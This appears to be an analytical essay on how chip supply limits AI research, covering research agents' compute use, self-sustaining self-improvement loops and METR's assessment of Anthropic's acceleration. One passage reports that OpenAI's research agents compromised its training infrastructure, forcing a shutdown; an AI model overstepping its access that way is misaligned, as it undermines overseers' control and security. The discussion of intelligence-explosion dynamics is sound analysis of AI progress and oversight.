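Other improvements shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. The best new ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Many published claims of larger gains came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. A lab that believed such a claim could use a large training run on a method that barely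 helps. Even on small models, finding this out required carefully tuning every optimizer.

Loss is also easier to predict than what a model can do. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But the "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes a reasoning task on which earlier models did worse as they got larger, a trend that GPT-4 reversed. Small models can't do some tasks at all, so a method meant to improve performance on those tasks may score zero in every small-scale test. The lab then has to test the method on an easier, related task or use a larger model.

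Small tests can therefore save a lot of compute on most questions, but some of the most valuable questions still need experiments at close to frontier scale. This suggests that both of Whitfill and Wu's models are partly right, and that how easily labs can substitute labour for chips depends on the kind of idea they are testing.

### How labs with few chips keep up

Labs that can't buy enough chips have the strongest reason to use all these methods. DeepSeek is the best-known example. Training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls, according to the model's December 2024 technical report. The invented lab's 1,000 accelerators would take about 21 weeks to supply that many GPU-hours.

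Several methods made this possible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves most of the calculation. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster but less exact. Another method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data the model stores about the text it is processing. In DeepSeek's previous model, V2, it helped cut this memory by 93% compared with an older model, which left more chip capacity for serving customers or for research. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek developed GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same question, so the lab doesn't need to train a second large model to evaluate them.

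DeepSeek couldn't find these methods with tiny tests alone. Before using 8-bit training for V3, the lab compared it with higher-precision training on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the larger about a third the size of V3. The loss differed by less than 0.25%. The 2.788 million GPU-hours exclude all earlier research and trial runs, so the figure doesn't show how many experiments DeepSeek needed.

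Epoch AI estimates that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is very speculative. In April 2026, it examined whether labs with a tenth of the chips can generally make up the difference. These labs can invent better methods, copy those of the leading labs, or train on the outputs of other companies' models. To close the gap, a method has to help them more than it helps the leaders, because if both become twice as efficient, the leaders still have ten times as much effective compute.

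Epoch AI doubts that a shortage of chips makes labs more inventive overall. Labs with fewer chips have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and they lose less when a training run fails. But leading labs can test more ideas at larger scales, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

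Copying is quicker than inventing. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a lab that copies still needs time to find out what works and train its own model, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Leading labs can also easily copy from the others, because many of the others publish their models.

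The most useful shortcut is probably to train a small model on a stronger one's answers, which is loosely called distillation. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. R1 itself scored 97.3% and 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8% on the science questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and the smaller models may do worse outside the usually reported tests.

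Epoch AI thinks these labs can narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably can't close it. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Part of what these labs achieve also depends on other labs' chips, because when they copy a method or train on a stronger model's answers, they benefit from experiments that a richer lab has already run. If every lab had only DeepSeek's supply of chips, there would be fewer such results to copy.

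## What changes when research agents run on the same chips

Better scheduling, early stopping and smaller tests free chip time for experiments. Research agents use some of that time, because more agent labour takes more inference compute. Before agents, a lab hired people for labour and bought chips for experiments. Now the same chips can supply both, so a lab that is short of chips may also be short of labour.

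### How many chips the agents take

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and one researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. Until June, the research organisation's agents worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

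OpenAI also said in a July statement, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

Calculating how many chips this takes from customer prices gives too high a number. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15% of what its paying customers paid on the compute to serve them. If the same is true of OpenAI, $600 of inference at customer prices costs the company about $90, enough to rent roughly 33 GPU-hours at the October price. If the invented lab's 50 researchers all used agents this much, five days a week, the agents would take about 6% of its chip time, or over 70% if they all used as much as the heaviest tenth of users at OpenAI.

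Suppose the lab gives its agents a fifth of its 1,000 accelerators. The other 800 can run

800 × 168 × 0.80 ÷ 1,120 = 96 experiments a week,

down from 120. That is fewer than the 100 it completed before it had any AI, even though its staff can now prepare 156.

Agents that only add experiments to the queue slow this lab down, but the lab could still gain if they made the experiments better. To get the same 72 informative experiments out of 96 as it got out of 120, it would need three quarters of them to be informative instead of 60%. The agents could also design experiments that use less compute. Cutting the average experiment by a fifth, from 1,120 GPU-hours to 896, would let the remaining chips run 120 a week again.

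### The best split between agents and experiments

The formula from Redwood Research that Kwa quotes gives research labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Suppose agents do all the labour. A is the number of chips that run agents, E is the number that run experiments, and N is the total:

pace = A^0.55 × E^0.45, where A + E = N.

Moving one chip from experiments to agents raises the pace by a fraction of about 0.55/A and lowers it by about 0.45/E. The lab should keep moving chips until the two are equal:

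0.55/A = 0.45/E, so A = 0.55N.

The best split is therefore 55% for agents and 45% for experiments. For the invented lab, without human researchers, the formula gives:

| Share of chips for agents | Experiments per week | Pace compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 114 | 37% |
| 20% | 96 | 74% |
| 35% | 78 | 92% |
| 55% | 54 | 100% |
| 80% | 24 | 85% |

At the best split between agents and experiments, the lab runs fewer than half as many experiments as its chips could handle, but much more thought goes into each one. The split doesn't have to be exact, since giving agents anywhere from a third to three quarters of the chips achieves at least 90% of the best pace.

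If an automated lab doubles its chips and keeps the same split, the pace of research also doubles, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. With a fixed human staff, doubling the chips doubles only E, which makes research 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. An automated lab would therefore gain much more from each purchase of chips. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a scenario of full self-improvement in which compute alone limits the pace of progress.

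This result assumes that agents can do every research task. If people still had to do part of the work, with an exponent of 0.20 that left 0.35 for agents, doubling the chips would make research 2^0.80 = 1.74 times as fast, and the best share of chips for agents would be 44%. The formula also leaves out duplicated work among agents running in parallel. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of AI capability. Gan chose this assumption for a scenario and didn't estimate it, but under it, doubling the chips would make research only 1.41 times as fast.

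The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that progress would double if research labour became about five times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.43 for labour. It disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one the company observes. If that means an uplift of about 40 times, the exponent is 0.19. With exponents that add up to 1, the best share for agents would be 43% on Redwood Research's figure and 19% on Anthropic's. Both figures are for faster labour, and adding more agents at the same speed probably helps less, so a lab should be cautious about the higher shares.

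Better agents also change the best split of chips between agents and experiments if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. Under the formula above, agents that become ten times as efficient make research 3.5 times as fast, and their share of the chips stays at 55%. In the CES function with r = −0.4 and the same starting share, their share should fall to about 39%, because experiments have become the scarcer input.

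### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Agents can help find better algorithms, which lead to better agents. Cunningham and colleagues modeled this loop. In their framework, research staff, AI models, the inference compute that runs those models and experiment compute all contribute to better algorithms. Better algorithms, training compute and data produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while staff and chips stay fixed.

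A shortage of any input, such as experiment compute, can weaken the loop. It sustains itself when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so the return is 1. For the last number they use 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The middle number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives the threshold of 15% per point.

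Their estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, uses the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly found any uplift. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point. A more plausible 2.5-fold uplift would give 6% per point, and a gain of 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold uplift. The gain in total research effort is smaller still, because labour is only one of the inputs.

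So the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself by mid-2026, but this conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold drops to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research inputs may be growing faster than they assumed because of the rapid growth of agents. If inputs grow fivefold a year while algorithms improve only threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

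They also suggest estimating the middle number from what labs spend. A lab that divides its budget well gives each input a share equal to that input's exponent, as in the 55% calculation. The gain in research effort from a one-point improvement is then the agents' share of R&D spending multiplied by the percentage of extra agents the point is worth. Older research suggests that one point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more agents. A one-point improvement would therefore raise research effort by at most 3% if agents take a tenth of the spending, and by 8% to 17% if they take 55%. By this calculation, a lab that had automated all its research labour would be near the threshold, more likely below it than above.

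This second estimate is even rougher than the first, because the value of a point comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and models, and because labs publish almost nothing about their spending on agents. The estimate still gives one reason to expect the feedback to strengthen as labs move more of their R&D budgets to agents.

An acceleration could also be temporary. If agents can improve only the part of a training method that uses half the compute, they can at most double the method's efficiency, by Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because agents are better at some parts of the work than others.

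### More efficient agents and more capable ones

A lab can get more out of its agents by reducing the compute each one needs or by giving them abilities they didn't have. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI argues that these are different. He rejects the assumption in many models of AI progress that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

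His model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in the main calculation. The model's equation gives these values for research capacity, compared with what the human staff could do alone:

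| Agent labour compared with the human staff | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, the lab soon has more agent labour than it can use, because people still have to do the rest. But if the agents can do only as much work as the staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% achieves nothing, because the same amount of labour has to cover more tasks. Research therefore accelerates only if the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of agent labour both grow fast enough, and a rapid gain in one can't make up for a slow gain in the other.

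Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate growth in agents' efficiency and in the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. When cumulative research effort doubles, agents become about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling that an acceleration requires. The ceiling rises 11-fold, well above the requirement. When he varies the inputs across the published estimates, he finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of cases, though he stresses that this isn't a probability. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, and it is also the input on which existing estimates disagree most.

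The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task takes a skilled person when AI succeeds at it half the time. It assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, given the distribution of task lengths Tadepalli uses. But length is a poor guide to how hard AI finds tasks that require research taste. Choosing between two projects may take a person an hour and still be harder for an agent than a week of coding.

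The larger problem is that Tadepalli's model includes only the inference compute that runs agents, and leaves out the chips for experiments and training. A shortage of chips for experiments could cap research even after agents had taken over nearly all the human tasks. More efficient agents would ease this somewhat, since the lab could move some of the agents' chips to experiments.

Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, an agent with better research taste than any human counts only as a more efficient agent. Some tasks also always remain for people, so the model can't represent a fully automated lab.

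### What labs report about their agents

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. As Tadepalli describes it, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this index, Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check whether Claude leads the hard parts or mostly the routine ones.

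If AI could do every task it leads without human help, research capacity in Tadepalli's model would be at most about 2.2 times what the staff could do without AI, even with unlimited agents. The real limit is probably higher, because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead.

Anthropic had less evidence in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

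OpenAI announced in September that, by its own metrics, it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

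The intern still needs human direction, according to OpenAI's other figures. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. The agents' work on high-level planning had grown since January but was still a minimal part of their output.

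Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*. He has an interest in promoting the model, but OpenAI also seemed likely to offer few human internships. A lab that leaves its experiments to agents will train fewer people with the research taste to direct those agents, which could cause a shortage of such people later.

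### Whether more agents relieve the people

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also have to instruct the agents, correct them and check their work. Adding agents helps with some of these tasks but creates more work in the others.

Agents have most clearly succeeded at technical support. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also asked fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those questions. Agents evidently removed a delay that had taken up both researchers' and helpers' time.

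Checking is harder to hand over to agents. Human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Chan and colleagues expect people's work to shift towards checking that agents have designed and run experiments correctly. More agents produce more code, experiments and decisions to check, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge that helps them spot errors. Agents can review each other's work, but they may miss the same errors.

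*My picture of the present in AI* describes agents' code as generally sloppier and less well understood than code that human engineers write alone. It argues that much AI research can tolerate this because experiments are usually small, fairly self-contained projects. That is a good reason to let agents work freely on small tests, but not on near-frontier experiments.

The time a researcher spends supervising agents limits how many they can use. Suppose each task takes a researcher 20 minutes to explain, correct and check. In an eight-hour day, the researcher can handle 24 tasks, however many agents are available. If agents needed only 10 minutes of attention per task, the researcher could handle 48. Extra agents of the same quality would mostly wait for instructions. So beyond some point, a lab gains more from making its agents more reliable than from adding more of them.

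Better agents may also help people choose experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts. Ranking ideas is probably one of the best uses of agents for a lab short of chips, because it takes much less compute than testing them. But while a lab gets a benchmark score soon after an experiment, it may not know for years whether it chose the right research direction. Agents therefore have far fewer examples to learn from when choosing directions, and running more copies of them doesn't provide more examples.

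People still decide whether to scale up or release a model, partly because labs don't trust agents to make those decisions. Agents can also create more of this work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. For more than two weeks afterwards, most of the chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models were used to test safety and security improvements.

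## What the measured speed-up at Anthropic says about bottlenecks

Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's count of agent hours measure how much work agents do, but not whether a lab's models improve faster because of it. If coding was a bottleneck and agents removed it, progress should have sped up until something else held it back. METR tried to measure any such speed-up at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

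METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI for research. It also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, even in compute for experiments. This is surprising because many researchers complain about a shortage of chips.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

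The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

In a summary quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR says it received data including benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few other pieces of information.

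METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This estimate relies on models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. The system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

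The size of the speed-up is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. METR's other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

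The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. Choosing a research direction is a messier task, so the index could rise twice as fast while the models' research taste improved no faster than before.

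The estimate may also be too low. METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. METR also found that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

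Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's contribution is also missing. Outsiders therefore can't see how METR arrived at its estimate or why it concluded that experiment compute wouldn't hold Anthropic back.

The full report might not settle these questions either. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

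Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and risk handing other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable, but it means labs are least willing to publish the most useful evidence about bottlenecks.

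### Training compute and experiment compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but at the same rate as in earlier years, so it can't explain why progress sped up.

METR's statement covers only training compute, so Anthropic could have sharply increased the compute for its experiments without contradicting it. Some accounts of the study turned the statement into a broader claim. Rodriguez says METR ruled out "more computing power" as the explanation, and The Indian Express summarised the finding as "More compute is not the driver".

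A post on the online forum LessWrong, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, made this objection in November. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, the post identifies only two statements in METR's public report that bear on R&D compute. One rules out training compute as the cause, and the other is the conclusion about bottlenecks. So the public report doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. METR's summary of the data it received doesn't list experiment compute separately, although the full list may have.

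METR found no sign that bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

One researcher METR interviewed seems to contradict it, saying they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. A third said "claudification" lets them try many more experiments at once.

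One would expect these remarks from a lab where AI writes most of the code. But they are only a few quotes from about 15 interviews, and the other interviewees may have had different problems.

METR and the researcher can both be right, because METR was asking whether a shortage would stop progress and the researcher was describing what limits the work now. Research can keep getting faster even while chips are the bottleneck. Suppose the invented lab keeps its chips fully used and buys 5% more every month. After a year it would run about 215 experiments a week instead of 120, if its staff and agents could prepare that many.

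The LessWrong post interprets METR's conclusion in much the same way, arguing that a lack of experiment compute won't stop Anthropic because the company can keep adding more. This is plausible for a company with roughly $800 billion of computing contracts, but we can infer little from it about a lab that can't get more chips.

Staff surveys also suggest that something other than researchers' own speed limits progress. In the autumn, staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold gain would make research nearly four times as fast even with no additional chips. METR measured about half that speed. Either staff greatly overestimate their gains, as METR suspects, or much of the extra work does little to improve the models.

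### Dividing the credit between AI and compute

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress was 90% faster than before, so if that increase is split proportionally, AI would have added 72 percentage points and other causes the remaining 18. Without AI, Anthropic would then have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

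The LessWrong author argues that much of this 80% belongs to compute. The argument starts from Greenblatt's formula, in this form:

pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour and C is R&D compute, which the author treats separately from training compute. With this formula, one more unit of compute raises the pace by

0.45 × (L/C)^0.55.

A lab should add compute until the gain from one more unit is worth only what the unit costs. Suppose AI now multiplies research labour by K. Each unit of compute becomes more valuable, because there are more good experiments waiting to use it. If the price of compute doesn't change, the lab should keep buying until L/C is back where it was, which means multiplying compute by K as well. The pace then rises by

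K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

Because these gains multiply, the author divides the credit according to the exponents, assigning 55% of the joint gain to AI and 45% to compute. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes. The author concedes that the calculation is rough.

K and the increase in C refer only to changes beyond the old trend. Anthropic's R&D compute was already growing during the period of slower progress before October 2025. For compute to explain part of the acceleration, it must have grown more than it would have without AI.

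The weakest assumption is that compute has a constant price. A lab that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and customers. The first few hundred chips may come from work that hardly matters, but eventually the lab has to turn away paying customers. So the opportunity cost of an extra chip rises with the number the lab has already moved.

If the price rises in proportion to C^g, the lab buys less:

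C grows by a factor of K^(0.55 / (0.55 + g)).

AI's share of the joint gain is then (0.55 + g) / (1 + g). For example, if the price rises 2.5-fold each time the lab doubles its compute, g is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32. Compute then grows by only K^0.29, and AI's share is 81%.

| Price of compute after each doubling | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration | Uplift needed to double the pace |
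|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% | 2.0 |
| 1.5 times as high | 72% | 57% | 2.5 |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% | 2.8 |
| The lab can't add compute at any price | 100% | 80% | 3.5 |

Barlark reports that, by the author's numbers, AI accounts for 80% of the joint gain only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Even then, AI's share is only 64% of the whole acceleration. Under this division of credit, AI alone would account for METR's full 80% only if Anthropic had added no extra R&D compute.

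The price of extra compute probably rose quite steeply over the year METR studied. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had to order much of what it used in October 2026 before it knew how useful AI would be for research. Any extra had to be bought at high short-term prices or diverted from other work. Assuming that every chip costs the same is therefore more reasonable over several years than over one, and the 44% for AI is probably too low.

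However, if labour and compute are complements, as the staff quotes suggest, compute again gets more of the credit. Extra labour is then worth little without chips, so the lab is willing to pay more for them. The author calculates that AI's share would stay below 75% even if the price quadrupled with every doubling.

### Objections to the calculation

Anthropic might not have moved its compute fast enough. For AI to get 80% of the joint gain at a constant price, Anthropic must have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. For example, if AI had multiplied labour by 2.5, the company should have increased R&D compute 2.5-fold beyond its usual growth but would have increased it only 1.3-fold. The author would be "shocked" by such a slow adjustment, because leading labs think constantly about how to divide their chips.

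Anthropic's prospectus provides some support, because R&D took a growing share of the company's compute spending. But that share also covers final training runs and agents, so the accounts don't show that compute for experiments grew more than usual.

Agents also make it hard to separate labour from compute. In the formula, an agent that writes code adds to labour, L, but it runs on chips. A lab that doubles its research labour by running many more agents therefore also uses more compute.

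A much higher exponent for labour would also support METR's figure. With an exponent of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI would account for 72% of the acceleration and compute for only 8%. The author finds such an extreme split implausible. Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than R&D compute, so if labs spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

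Anthropic's more recent figures give a wide range for labour's exponent. Its R&D compute cost at least 1.9 times as much as its staff in the first half of 2026, which would make the exponent no more than about 0.34. Adding the stock costs that Anthropic hadn't yet recorded raises this limit to nearly 0.6. Both calculations include salespeople and other staff who do no research, and both results are well below 0.9.

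But labs probably don't spend in proportion to what each input contributes. One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's study thought extra researchers would help Anthropic much more than extra chips. With that commenter's numbers and a constant chip price, AI would account for about three quarters of the joint gain. This estimate is also a guess, but it is at least as well supported as the exponents in Greenblatt's formula.

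Estimates of researcher uplift offer a separate check. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithmic progress makes up about 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data. If the contribution from training compute and data continued at its old rate, AI would have had to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 to add METR's 72 percentage points. That would take a researcher uplift of 3.2 to 4.2 with no extra experiment compute, or 1.9 to 2.2 if experiment compute grew as fast as labour.

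The best estimates of uplift for mid-2026 were between 1.5 and 2.5, so METR's result is easier to explain if experiment compute grew too. Uplift had probably risen by October, when staff were using stronger internal models, so this isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to think the LessWrong author is at least partly right.

### Whether compute added because of AI counts as AI's contribution

The LessWrong author also offers a charitable reading of METR's 80%. METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra R&D compute because that compute became worth buying only when AI could use it.

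The invented lab shows why this way of counting is fair and why it can mislead. If the lab bought 300 more accelerators, it could run all 156 experiments that its staff, using AI, can prepare each week.

| Experiments completed per week | 1,000 accelerators | 1,300 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 100 |
| With AI | 120 | 156 |

The lab gains 56 experiments a week. AI alone would have added 20, and new chips alone would have added none, because they would have sat idle. The other 36 needed both, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit for them between AI and chips.

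The 36 should count as AI's contribution if the question is what would happen if Anthropic stopped using AI for research, but not if the question is what AI could do at a lab with a fixed number of chips. METR's 80% may be a good answer to the first question, but people who cite it as evidence that compute doesn't limit research are using it to answer the second.

The distinction also affects how well caps on compute would slow research. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has proposed capping both R&D compute and training compute. If Anthropic's acceleration came from AI alone, a cap on experiment compute would do little to slow it. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab whose AI doubles research labour would go twice as fast if it could double its compute too. If a cap kept its compute on the old trend, it would go only about 1.5 times as fast, so the cap would remove about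 half of the speed-up.

### Other causes of the acceleration

Some of the faster progress came from people. Claude Mythos Preview was a large jump over earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic called its interviews with the people who made the advances its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support publicly, because the details were sensitive.

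A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration if the measurement period is short. Suppose a company makes eight months of progress in two months and improves at its usual rate for the other ten. Over the year it makes 18 months of progress, which is 1.5 times its usual pace. One advance by human researchers could therefore account for more than half of the measured speed-up, even if AI had contributed nothing.

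In the spring, Todd found explanations of this kind more plausible than a lasting gain in researchers' productivity (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or made a one-off jump in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. Such a jump brings future progress forward, but a lab can't keep repeating it.

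Unlike Todd, METR could see training compute directly and could see that later internal models continued the faster trend. Its 80% figure also applies to the acceleration in October 2026, by which time the effects of one earlier advance should have mattered less. But a few models over a few months are a small sample, and the most useful evidence on what caused their gains is probably in the redacted part.

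The result surprised METR too. It had expected that diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute would make a large acceleration unlikely unless other inputs grew remarkably. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. *My picture of the present in AI* gave a similar estimate, partly because experiments need compute as well as labour. METR's study is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic views of how much AI could speed up a lab that was short of chips. It is weaker evidence about a lab with a fixed supply, because Anthropic's supply was growing quickly.

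### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic gave an estimate close to METR's before METR published its own. The company said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured the models' improvement.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

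The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI enables it to make two years of progress in one. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed this threshold. But the difference between 1.9 and 2 is much smaller than METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so none of these estimates can show precisely when a lab reaches such a threshold.

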